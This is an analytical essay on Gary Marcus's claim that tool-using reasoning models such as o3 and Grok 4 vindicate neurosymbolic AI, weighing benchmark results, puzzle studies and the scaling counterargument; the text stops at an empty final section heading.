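# Gary Marcus's claim that tool-using reasoning models vindicate neurosymbolic AI

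## What Marcus claimed in July 2025, and the dispute behind it

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for this combination since the 1990s. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), he claimed that the leading AI companies had adopted the approach without admitting it. His main examples were OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, two chatbot models that can write and run computer programs while working on a question, and that often do better when they can.

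The essay appeared in mid-July. In it, Marcus describes the 9 July launch of Grok 4 as "a few nights ago", and the technology newsletter Gilbane Advisor (2025) listed the essay on 30 July.

The dispute is mostly about how to interpret the scores. Marcus takes them as evidence that neural networks need to be paired with symbolic systems. His critics reply that they would expect networks to learn to use tools as a result of scaling, which means training larger networks with more data and computing power.

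### Two traditions

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, with a numerical weight on each connection. During training, an algorithm called back-propagation uses many examples, such as images of handwritten digits with the correct labels, to adjust the weights so that each input tends to produce the right output. Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto computer scientist who did much to revive neural networks, is Marcus's main opponent in this dispute. In his undated slides *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, he contrasted training a network with the old way of getting a computer to do something, which was to write a program that spells out every step.

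A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text. ChatGPT, Grok and Claude run on LLMs. A reasoning model, such as o3 or Grok 4, is an LLM trained further to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers.

Symbolic systems include computer programs, algebra and formal logic. Marcus explains them with the equation y = 3x + 2, where x and y are variables that can stand for any number. Setting x to 3 binds the variable to a particular instance, and the operations (multiply by 3, add 2) then give y = 11. The same operations give 26,742,623 when x is 8,914,207. The system needs no similar examples first, because the rule is defined for every number.

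The drawback is that somebody has to supply the rules. In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat started Cyc, a project to write common sense down in logical form. It now holds more than 25 million statements, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus conceded that thousands of person-years of work on Cyc had not produced compelling results.

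Marcus's case against relying on networks alone goes back to a 1997 experiment. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, showing them only even numbers. They learned to copy even numbers, including some they had not seen, but when given 1111 (fifteen), they returned 1110 (fourteen). The last digit of an even binary number is always 0, so the networks had learned to put a 0 there whatever the input was. Adding units or layers did not help. A person who sees the same few examples grasps the rule "copy every digit" and applies it to the last digit too.

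These networks had at most three layers, and Marcus acknowledges that such results depend heavily on how the experimenter encodes the problem. The experiment exposes a weakness in one kind of network but doesn't establish whether much larger networks of a different design share it. Much of the later dispute depends on whether they do.

It remains an open question how closely neural and symbolic systems must be integrated to count as neurosymbolic. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) describe a family of approaches that includes LLMs with code interpreters, though they acknowledge in a footnote that including them is debatable.

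### How a tool call works

An LLM produces text and nothing else. It cannot run a program, open a file or search the web. Tool use depends on a harness, the ordinary software around the model, and a typical call to a code interpreter goes like this:

1. The harness passes the model the user's question, along with a description of the tools on offer.
2. The model writes a program as text, usually in the language Python, in a format that marks it as a request to run code.
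3. The harness recognises the request and hands the program to the code interpreter, which executes it.
4. The harness adds the output, or the error message if the program failed, to the text the model has in front of it.
5. The model continues from this longer text. It may answer the user, or correct the program and try again.

The network's weights stay the same throughout. All that changes is the text from which the model makes its next prediction.

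In the essay, Marcus reproduces part of a program that o3 wrote to draw sixty pieces of fruit in a grid. One line sets the width of the picture to columns × (2 × radius + spacing) + spacing. With a fruit radius of 45 and a spacing of 25, this is 115 × columns + 25, which has the same form as 3x + 2. The interpreter calculates a width of 1,175 pixels for ten columns, and it would be just as exact for ten thousand.

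However, the neural network generated the formula. If the formula had been wrong, the interpreter would have executed it correctly and still returned the wrong width. A tool call makes the execution of a procedure reliable, but the network still selects the procedure.

### Marcus's position from 2001 to 2024

By Marcus's own summary, his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) named three things that AI needs: operations over variables; structured representations, so that "horse rides astronaut" means something different from "astronaut rides horse"; and records of individuals kept separate from knowledge about kinds, as in a database. Without such records, he warned, systems would overgeneralise and attribute to an individual what is merely typical of its kind. He now regards the hallucinations of LLMs, their fluent false statements, as that prediction come true.

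In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus (2018) listed ten concerns about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, including its need for large amounts of data and its poor transfer to situations unlike the training examples. He also wrote that the field should keep deep learning as "one tool among many" and combine it with symbolic systems. A chatbot with a code interpreter fits that description fairly well. But he also called for microprocessor-like operations to be integrated into the networks themselves, which a model that sends its program to separate software lacks.

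In his 2020 paper, Marcus set out four steps towards robust AI, only one of which was the hybrid architecture. He wrote that hybrids might be necessary but were "surely not sufficient". The other steps were large-scale knowledge, reasoning, and cognitive models, meaning internal records of what exists in a situation, updated as things change. He called the need for such models his most central claim.

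Marcus already used a broad definition of hybrid AI in that paper, five years before he applied it to o3, though some readers in 2025 suspected he had stretched the definition to claim a win. He counted Google Search and DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as hybrids. He also complained that some hybrids went unacknowledged. OpenAI's robot hand for solving a Rubik's cube, for example, used a conventional symbolic algorithm to plan the moves, but OpenAI never used the words "hybrid" or "symbolic" in its account.

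"Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Marcus's 2022 article in the magazine Nautilus, criticised the slogan "Scale is all you need". He defined scaling as it was then usually understood, as more data and more computing power for pretraining, the long first stage in which an LLM learns to predict text. He argued that scaling alone would not cure errors of reasoning, hallucinations or misalignment (behaviour at odds with what people want from the system). Companies have since also used computing power for further training after pretraining and for longer reasoning before each answer, which this narrow definition excludes. Gains from these uses do not refute the article, but they do not by themselves show that symbols were responsible either.

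Marcus had made an earlier version of the vindication argument in July 2024, in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, based on two of DeepMind's mathematics systems. His 2025 essay extended it to chatbots.

### Hinton's opposition

Hinton's objection rests on his view of what thinking is. In his slides he presents AI as a sixty-year battle between two ideas of intelligence, one based on manipulating symbolic expressions by rules and the other on learning connection strengths in a network. His best example is machine translation. Its input and output are both strings of symbols, and linguists know many of the rules, so it ought to have suited symbolic AI perfectly. But the approach that broke through in 2014 converted a sentence into a large pattern of neural activity, then converted that pattern into a sentence in the other language. Hinton concludes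 that a thought is such a pattern and is nothing like a symbolic expression.

His best-known remarks are harsher. At a Stanford workshop in 2015, by Marcus's account, he likened belief in symbols to belief in the luminiferous aether, the medium physicists once thought light needed to travel. Marcus quoted the remark in 2020 and again in 2025.

Marcus reports that Hinton told a G7 audience in 2018 that joining networks to symbols was like adding electricity to a petrol engine when one could simply build an electric car. In *On the relevance of logic for AI*, Vaishak Belle, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, also reports a comparison with petrol engines, but in his version Hinton was criticizing any effort spent on symbols, and Belle does not mention hybrids. Belle is not a neutral source, since he later wrote the 2026 paper with Marcus. He adds that Hinton's position seems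 to have changed over the years, and that it is hard to tell what mixture of symbols and learning Hinton would now accept.

Marcus also quotes Hinton as saying that recent progress had come from data, "not from people putting programs inside". Marcus replies that a code interpreter is exactly such a program. He is partly right, because people wrote the interpreter. But the model writes the program that solves the problem, and Hinton was objecting to people doing that work by hand.

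Marcus goes further, claiming that Hinton's influence probably delayed tools like OpenAI's Code Interpreter, released in 2023, by years. He gives no evidence for the delay beyond the hostile remarks. An interpreter is little use to a model that can't write working programs, and LLMs became good at writing them only in the early 2020s. His complaint about an intellectual monoculture is stronger about money than about opinion. In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone could reach human-level intelligence, and Scientific American reported that the vast majority said no.

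### The argument of the 2025 essay

Much of the essay is history and grievance. Its argument, taken out of that setting, has four premises:

1. Neural networks learn well but generalise poorly, while symbolic systems generalise well but do not learn.
2. Scaling up pretraining has reached diminishing returns.
3. An LLM that calls a code interpreter is a neurosymbolic system, and so are DeepMind's AlphaGo, AlphaFold, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry.
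4. Models with symbolic tools often outperform models without them, as Grok 4's test results show.

Marcus concludes that neurosymbolic AI has proved its value and is "on track to be a major part of AI's future".

Marcus's evidence on diminishing returns is uneven. He cites the investor Marc Andreessen, who said in November 2024 that several models were hitting the same ceiling, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who he says more or less acknowledged the same. But in the words Marcus quotes, Nadella describes a debate about whether scaling had hit a wall, without agreeing that it had. The flattening curve of Grok 4's scores without tools is stronger evidence.

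Marcus counts more than code interpreters as neurosymbolic. He says reasoning models also borrow from symbolic AI when they search through several solutions and combine the results, and he suspects that most companies train their models on data generated by symbolic rules. He names only the Chinese company DeepSeek as having said so openly. If all of this counts, hardly any current model is purely neural, even with its tools switched off. That is hard to reconcile with his use of Grok 4's scores without tools as a strong test of pure scaling.

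He also claims that OpenAI builds the ability to call Python into its systems, "rather than learning it". Critics who see tool use as a learned skill reject that claim.

### Three claims of different strength

The most modest part of Marcus's conclusion is that systems with a code interpreter "often outperform those that lack symbolic tools", at least on a range of tasks. Researchers can test this by running the same model on the same questions with and without the tool.

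Marcus's cause claim is that many recent improvements are "likely coming from improvements in using symbolic tools, rather than scaling". He infers that huge investments in data centres rest on a misunderstanding. Comparing a model's scores with and without tools cannot test this claim. Suppose one model scores 20% without tools, and its successor scores 60% without them and 65% with them. Tools help the successor, so the benefit claim holds, but 40 of the 45 points it gained over the older model came without tools. Testing the cause claim requires comparing successive models and knowing something about what changed in their training.

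Marcus's necessity claim is about the future. He says a neurosymbolic basis is "likely to be necessary but not sufficient" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth and flexibility of human thought. Belle and Marcus repeat the claim and give a reason: reliable answers about objects in the world require a model of that world, which neurosymbolic methods can provide. Successful hybrids cannot prove the claim, however many there are, because another route might also work. A purely neural system with general intelligence would seem to refute it, but in 2020 Marcus said he would count a successful network as a victory for symbols as well as for networks if its parts turned out to correspond to variables, bindings and operations. Only a network with no such parts would be a defeat for symbols. The claim can therefore be refuted, but only by understanding the inside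 of a system that nobody had built when he wrote.

Marcus hedged his strongest claims the most. He doubted that anyone had found the right way to combine networks and symbols, and he granted that adding a code interpreter to an LLM might not lead to AGI. He thought it might be a mistake to keep an LLM at the core of future systems, and he agreed with the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss that far closer integration was needed. o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor, o1, and he still did not trust its reasoning. Because a network writes the code, he expected good programs for familiar problems and faulty ones for unfamiliar problems. He added that coding agents "inevitably fall apart" on more complex tasks that require reasoning. He was judging the agents of mid-2025, and his judgment no longer holds for those of late 2026.

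## The case that tool use supports hybrid AI

### Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam

Marcus wrote that Grok 4's results on Humanity's Last Exam "seal the deal". Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the exam's 2,500 questions, which cover subjects from the classics to quantum chemistry. According to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, xAI reported that in internal testing Grok 4 scored 25.4% on its own and 38.6% with tools. Grok 4 Heavy, a version that puts several AI agents to work on each problem, scored 44.4%. These results had not yet appeared on the exam's leaderboard.

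xAI showed the scores on a graph at the launch, and in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* Marcus read two things from it. The scores without tools rose with computing power but levelled off a long way short of the maximum, which he took as a sign that scaling alone was running out. The scores with tools were much higher, which he took as proof of the value of symbols.

With tools, the same model scored 13.2 points higher on the same exam, getting about 50% more answers right, which supports the benefit claim. But the tools included web search as well as code execution, and the reported scores do not separate the two. Looking up a fact about Roman law, for example, can raise a model's score without any program applying a rule exactly.

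The further gain of 5.8 points from Heavy is harder to interpret. xAI describes Heavy as several independent agents that work in parallel and then evaluate one another's outputs. Marcus counts such pooling as symbolic, but it also uses more computing power on each question, so an advocate of scaling can attribute the gain to scaling.

He also reads the graph as showing that gains from computing power alone are levelling off, but this depends on the units of the horizontal axis, which he concedes are unclear. If each step along the axis multiplies computing power by ten, even a straight line means that each additional point scored takes far more computing power than the last. The same results plotted on an axis with equal increments would form a flattening curve, but neither graph would establish a ceiling. Without the units, a reader can't tell how quickly the computing power needed for each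 point was rising.

Two other scores in the Scientific American article count against the claim that tool use caused Grok 4's strong performance. With tools, Google's Gemini Pro scored 26.9% and OpenAI's o3 scored 24.9%. Grok 4 roughly matched both without tools, so tools cannot explain why it did so well against them.

Marcus also cited a mathematics contest in which tools raised Grok 4's score. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, which xAI paid for but did not control, advises readers to disregard such scores. xAI had let Grok 4 run Python on the AIME and the HMMT, two high-school contests whose problems are meant to be solved by hand. One AIME problem from 2025 asks how many ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. No model had solved it without code when Epoch AI wrote. With code it is easy, because a computer can check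 all of the roughly 387 million triples.

Marcus could reply that the system with code gets the answer, which is exactly his point. That reply does defend the benefit claim. But with code available, the problem tests whether a model can write a loop, and the higher score is little evidence of how well the model understands number theory.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The clearest case for code is the Tower of Hanoi, an old puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disc to its destination, then the *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs take 2^*n* − 1 moves. Three discs take 7 moves and eight take 255.

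In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others, chosen because their difficulty can be raised one step at a time. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its standard model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times and had to write out every move without running code. A simulator then checked each move.

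On easy puzzles the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models pulled ahead on harder ones, but on the hardest every model's accuracy fell to about zero. R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzles, and its accuracy collapsed at nine discs. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. When the researchers put the solution procedure in the prompt, so that the models had only to follow it, they still failed at about the same size. This result best supports Marcus, who had argued since the 1990s that networks cannot reliably apply an algorithm.

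Long procedures are hard for a model to carry out without tools because every move must be right. If the model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its chance of a perfect run of *m* moves is *p*^*m*.

| Accuracy per move | Chance of a perfect eight-disc run (255 moves) | Tallest tower with at least an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8% | 6 discs |
| 99.9% | 77% | 9 discs |
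| 99.99% | 97% | 12 discs |

A correct program needs only a few lines, and the interpreter runs it without error whether the tower has eight discs or twenty, which illustrates Marcus's case. His opponents can cite the same table, because cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the network solve towers three discs taller unaided. A better network therefore raises the limit, though it never removes it.

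In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) made a similar calculation for thirteen discs. Even a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would complete all 8,191 moves only 44% of the time. They argued that the Apple researchers should have compared their results with this baseline before inferring a limit on reasoning.

Real errors are not independent, though. *BeyondBench* (2025), a test of reasoning on freshly generated problems, records a small model's attempt at the Tower of Hanoi with seven discs. The first 22 moves were correct. At move 23 the model illegally put disc 5 on top of disc 3. It then produced some forty more invalid moves and stopped at move 63 of 127 with the false statement that every disc had reached its destination. Shojaee and colleagues also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong before move 50 with twelve discs, after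 getting past move 100 with ten. If the error rate were constant, the number of discs would not affect where the first error was likely to occur. When they removed the randomness from R1's output by making it always choose the most probable next word, it collapsed slightly earlier. Some of the failures must therefore be systematic, and the formula does not describe those.

### Criticisms of the Apple study

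Lawsen (2025) gave the quickest reply to Apple in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objecting that the models had run out of space. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Apple allowed them 64,000. At ten tokens a move, that is enough for a full solution with up to twelve or thirteen discs. But the models' performance collapsed on much smaller towers. In the later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues excluded towers of more than twelve discs and pointed out that the first wrong move in an eight-disc run typically came around move 40 or 50. Lawsen granted that the models failed below the token limit and suggested that they were choosing to cut long answers short. The models did write this in some outputs. Cutting answers short explains an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move near the beginning of the list.

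Lawsen was right to object to another puzzle, River Crossing. In it, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. Apple had included cases with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which are impossible to solve, and had marked the models wrong for not solving them. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases but kept their conclusion, because the models were already failing with three pairs, which need only eleven crossings.

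In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), Marcus dismissed Lawsen's paper as error-ridden, AI-generated and a joke. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing and had to correct errors in the first version. But some of the puzzles were impossible to solve, regardless of the paper's errors or who wrote it.

Lawsen also asked several models for a function that would print the solution for fifteen discs, instead of the 32,767 moves. Nearly all the answers were correct, though he ran too few trials to give a reliable rate. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) ran a fuller experiment in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, giving four models Apple's puzzles with and without a Python interpreter, five times at each size. The table shows the number of successes out of five with nine discs or nine blocks. In the second puzzle, Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks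 into a given order.

| Model | Hanoi, no tools | Hanoi, Python | Blocks World, no tools | Blocks World, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (standard) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen 3 (standard) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking (reasoning) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

With Python, all four models were still perfect at thirteen discs. Two other conditions help explain why. In one, the models wrote a program and then worked through it themselves, without an interpreter. In the other, they had a scratchpad where they could save their progress and continue. Neither method produced a single success at nine discs. Exact execution by software made the difference, as Marcus's argument requires, rather than writing the procedure as code or having extra memory.

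The Blocks World columns are less kind to him. All four models had the same interpreter, yet the reasoning models solved everything and the standard models mostly failed. On a third puzzle, in which red and blue checkers must change places, every model scored zero with three or more checkers a side, with or without Python. An interpreter is only as good as the program it receives. (Song and colleagues also report successes on River Crossing with seven or more pairs. They used Apple's boat sizes, with which those puzzles have no solution, so their checking must have been faulty there.)

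It also matters which part of the work the software takes over. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a program that tracked the puzzle's discs, blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each move. The models only had to choose the next move. They did worse than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, because they got stuck in loops, returning to earlier positions. The study covers single runs of two models on one puzzle. Still, it counts against any simple claim that symbolic tools help, because this tool was entirely symbolic and handled the bookkeeping, but the models needed help with the procedure itself.

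### Execution and reasoning

Shojaee and colleagues responded to the demand for tools by writing that they had set out to measure whether models could follow a chain of logical steps. If a model wrote a program to solve a famous puzzle, they said, that would only show it had seen such a program in training. They compared this to an exam on integration, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands the method. In their view, tools make AI more helpful but do not improve its reasoning.

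Khan and colleagues, of the drug company Pfizer, took the opposite view, arguing that the ban on code tested execution rather than reasoning. They gave OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini River Crossing puzzles without tools, and it sometimes declared solvable ones impossible. With Python, it solved a puzzle with twenty pairs and a boat for four. Its first plan was wrong, but it simulated the plan, detected the failure and switched to a method that worked. The older GPT-4o, with the same tool, also started with a wrong plan, but it ran the plan and presented the invalid result as a solution. These are single cases, but they suggest that a model can use an interpreter to discover that its plan is bad as well as to carry it out, provided that the model checks the result.

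A larger comparison gives some support to both sides. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, found that a code interpreter raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points. But the written reasoning was often better without tools, and it grew less coherent the more often a model called the tool. Errors shifted from arithmetic to logic and unjustified assumptions. These results support the claim that tools help, but only for final answers. Weak models may not get even more accurate answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a small model with little Python training that went down a long, wrong path on an AIME problem once it had the tool.

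There is also a mathematical argument for tools. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) considers tasks whose answer depends on a result that the model cannot predict. If the result contains 20 unpredictable bits, a model has less than one chance in a million of guessing it, while a model with the right tool gets it in one call. Each extra bit halves the chance of guessing, so for any limit on how much text a model can write, there are tasks that only a model with the tool can do. The argument is sound, but it applies to web search and external memory as well as to Python, so it supports tools in general rather than symbolic tools in particular. It is also weaker where a network could work out the result step by step, as it can with ordinary arithmetic.

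Some researchers claim far more for tools than Marcus does. "Tools Are All You Need", a contribution to *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), argues that a language model with reasoning tools is sufficient for true artificial intelligence. On this view, the model supplies fast, intuitive thinking and the tools supply slow, deliberate thinking. The errors that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found are a problem for that division of labour, because someone or something still has to choose the right assumptions before the tool can start. Marcus does not have to defend this view, because he considers hybrids necessary but not sufficient.

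### Claude Code

Marcus made his boldest causal argument in 2026, after the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and editing software, leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he gave Claude Code that title and pointed to a part of its code called print.ts. Its 3,167 lines are largely if-then rules, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. He wrote that pioneers of symbolic AI such as John McCarthy would have recognised it at once. He argued that Anthropic had used rules there because an LLM alone was too erratic for the job. "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling," he concluded. "It's better because it is neurosymbolic."

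The leak shows what Claude Code contains, but not which part made it better than earlier coding tools. Finding that out would require running the same model in different harnesses, and different models in the same harness. Marcus offers no such comparison. The puzzle experiments by Song and colleagues have this design on a small scale, and they show how misleading it can be to say "because of this, not that". In Blocks World with nine blocks, R1 never succeeded without a tool, V3 with Python succeeded once in five attempts, and R1 with Python succeeded every time. Marcus himself singled out "version 4.6" of Claude Code as impressive, but 4.6 is the number of the Claude model inside it, so a new network arrived along with whatever the harness contributed.

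Other critics reject the label because if-then rules around a model are ordinary software, and every commercial chatbot has some. One reader pointed out under Marcus's essay that OpenAI was already using simple string matching to check GPT-3's output for harmful content. Marcus suspects that GPT-4 had symbolic filters too. If such code is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, then the systems he spent years criticising were also neurosymbolic, and being neurosymbolic can't explain why Claude Code is better than they were. Print.ts is also a poor example of careful symbolic design, and Marcus himself calls the symbolic part of Claude Code "a mess" in a footnote.

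Marcus's argument would be stronger without print.ts. A coding agent can run the program it wrote, read the exact error message and try again, much as o4-mini did with its river crossings. Compilers and tests are symbolic systems, and their results do not depend on how plausible the code looks. This makes a good case that symbolic feedback contributes to coding agents, but without the missing experiments we can't tell how much it contributes compared with better networks.

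Robotics offers something closer to a direct comparison. Marcus reports a 2026 study in which Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University compared a neural network joined to a symbolic planner with models that turn camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. On a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best purely neural model 34%. With four blocks, which were new to both kinds of system, the scores were 78% and 0%. Marcus cautions that the hybrid was purpose-built, whereas he wants a general system that can work out what each situation requires.

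*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a similar advantage across model sizes. Its agents choose actions under a symbolic constraint that rules out any action the current situation does not allow, so the network does not have to work out at every step which actions are possible. With the constraint, open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable weights in a network) beat larger models that acted directly on their observations, and they generated less text. This result favours the cause claim more than the other evidence here does, because the smaller networks won. But here, too, the constraint was built into the system, whereas an LLM that writes its own program for a new problem has to supply the rules as well.

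## The case that tool use is compatible with scaling

Marcus's critics can accept that models do better with tools and still deny that this vindicates him. Their case depends on what "scaling" means. In the narrow view, pretraining with more data and computing power is enough to reach general intelligence. Tool use counts against that view, since a company that held it strictly would have had no reason to give o3 an interpreter or to train it further after pretraining.

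On the broad scaling view, progress comes from general methods of learning and search that improve as computing power grows, and learned tool use is one of the results. The classic statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta. In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess. Similar things happened in Go twenty years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. Each time, building researchers' own knowledge into a system helped at first, but progress then levelled off and a method that used more computation overtook theirs. Sutton concluded that people should build in only the methods by which a system makes discoveries, not the discoveries themselves.

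Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that scale, and nothing in his essay implies that pretraining is enough or that a network must do all the work itself. Marcus treats search as borrowed from symbolic AI, so both men can cite a system that learns and searches as support for their views.

### The argument in steps

The case for compatibility has three premises:

1. The network's learned weights determine whether the model calls a tool, what program it writes and what it makes of the output.
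2. The network acquired these skills in training. Nobody wrote rules telling it which problems call for code.
3. A general interpreter contains no knowledge of the particular task, so it is not the kind of hand-built component that Sutton warned against.

If all three hold, general learning produces tool use, as the broad view predicts. The first follows from how a tool call works, but the second contradicts Marcus's statement in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that OpenAI builds the capacity in. Three months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had announced that it trained o3 and the smaller o4-mini by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The training covered when to use tools as well as how. OpenAI added that it had increased the computing power for this stage tenfold and that performance was still improving,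 as it had with pretraining.

Marcus's sentence is true of the interpreter itself, which engineers built and connected. It also directly follows a passage about the 2023 Code Interpreter, not o3. But o3 is in the title of his essay, and OpenAI's account of how o3 learned to use tools contradicts him.

### How a model learns to use an interpreter

OpenAI published few details, but academic groups have described similar training in full. In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) trained two pretrained Qwen models on 28,740 competition mathematics questions. A model wrote 16 solutions to each question and could stop partway through a solution to run Python. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. The training method scores each solution by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the average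 is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so each correct solution scores about 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write the correct solutions and less likely to write the wrong ones.

This reward has no term for code, yet the share of solutions that contained code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 training steps, and more of the programs ran without errors. When the researchers added a penalty for programs that crashed, results did not improve. They suspect the penalty pushed the model towards overly simple code.

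However, the prompt asked the models to combine reasoning with programs, and they already wrote code in 40% of their solutions at the start because pretraining had taught them how. Other groups give their models more help. *ReTool* (2025) describes a method that first trains the model on curated worked examples with code, and only then applies rewards. During the reward stage, the model began to call the interpreter earlier in its solutions and to correct its own programs.

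This kind of training also answers an old technical objection. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and then chief AI scientist at Meta, called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning, according to Scientific American. The usual reason is that back-propagation works by measuring how a tiny change in each weight would alter the result, and a Python program does not change smoothly. Altering one character may do nothing, or it may crash the program. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by treating the interpreter as part of the outside world. Li and colleagues excluded the interpreter's output from the training calculation, so the model learned only from the text it had written. The network could still learn to use the interpreter, which remained entirely symbolic.

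### Stronger models get more from the same tool

If tools were driving progress in place of better networks, the same interpreter might be expected to help weak and strong models about equally. Li and colleagues tested models of two sizes on five sets of mathematics problems, allowing one tool call per solution. The table gives the average of the five scores. (For two of these entries the paper prints higher averages, which do not match its own scores.)

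| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no tool | 35.9% | 39.8% |
| Same model, with interpreter | 39.3% | 47.4% |
| Model trained by reward with interpreter | 48.5% | 56.1% |

The interpreter added about 3 points to the small model's average and nearly 8 to the large one's. On one contest, the tool lowered the small model's score from 62.5% to 55% but raised the large model's. This fits the Blocks World results of Song and colleagues, in which reasoning models made far better use of Python than standard ones. Two sizes of one model family can't establish a general law, and some of the contests have so few questions that a single answer moves the score by 3 points. Even so, the pattern is awkward for Marcus's causal claim, which sets tools against scaling, because the larger network gained more from the tool.

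The same table also contains some evidence for Marcus's view. The small model trained with the interpreter beat a model more than four times its size that had no tool. A fairer comparison, which holds the training method constant, also favours the tool. On the 2024 AIME, the large model trained by reinforcement learning with Python scored 14 points higher than one trained the same way without it.

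*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* supports the same conclusion. Lin and Xu gave an 8-billion-parameter model 256 attempts at each of 512 hard problems. On 15.4% of the problems, the trained model succeeded with Python and the text-only model never did. The reverse was true for 1.8%. The model with Python kept an advantage of about 9 points even on the problems least suited to computation, where it used short programs to test its guesses. Learning mattered in these experiments, but it produced weaker results without the interpreter.

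Lin and Xu also tried to improve on what the model had learned by adjusting the training to favour early use of code. The first code call moved from around the 4,000th token to around the 1,000th, and the number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy stayed the same. This is consistent with Sutton's view, since the adjustment imposed a human idea of good tool use on the model.

### Is an interpreter what Sutton warned against?

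In 2025 Sutton told Nature, in an article that Scientific American reprinted, that the bitter lesson still applies and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". A chess program's rule about when to trade queens is manually crafted in the sense that it contains a person's knowledge of chess. Python runs programs about chess, tax or protein folding equally well but has no such rules built in, so the model has to write the program itself.

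The third premise is weaker once the model can use Python's libraries. Lin and Xu give the example of a large system of linear equations, which a model can solve with one call to a numerical library. Mathematicians worked out the method, and programmers spent years refining the code. Sutton wanted agents that can discover as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered", and a numerical library contains many such discoveries. A defender of the broad view can reasonably reply that the model still learned when to use the library, much as an engineer does. But a defender who says this accepts that the system depends on symbolic knowledge that nobody expects the network to rediscover.

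Using a calculator for long division does not give someone a symbolic brain. It is evidence that brains are poor at long division and good at finding tools that help, but it is little evidence about how brains work. Marcus can correctly answer that his claim concerns the whole system, and that a person divides more reliably with a calculator than without one. But Hinton's claim that thoughts are patterns of neural activity is about the brain, so the usefulness of calculators does not refute it.

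Hand-built hybrids are a more direct challenge to Sutton. Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, combined a network that recognises objects with a symbolic program that answers questions about how they are arranged. Scientific American reports her estimate that a pure network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task, and that her hybrid needs a tenth as many. With 1% of the examples, the hybrid still reaches 92%. Sutton's theory allows for this, because he says built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. But he does not say how long the short term lasts, which makes the theory hard to test.

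### Did the companies adopt tools late and quietly?

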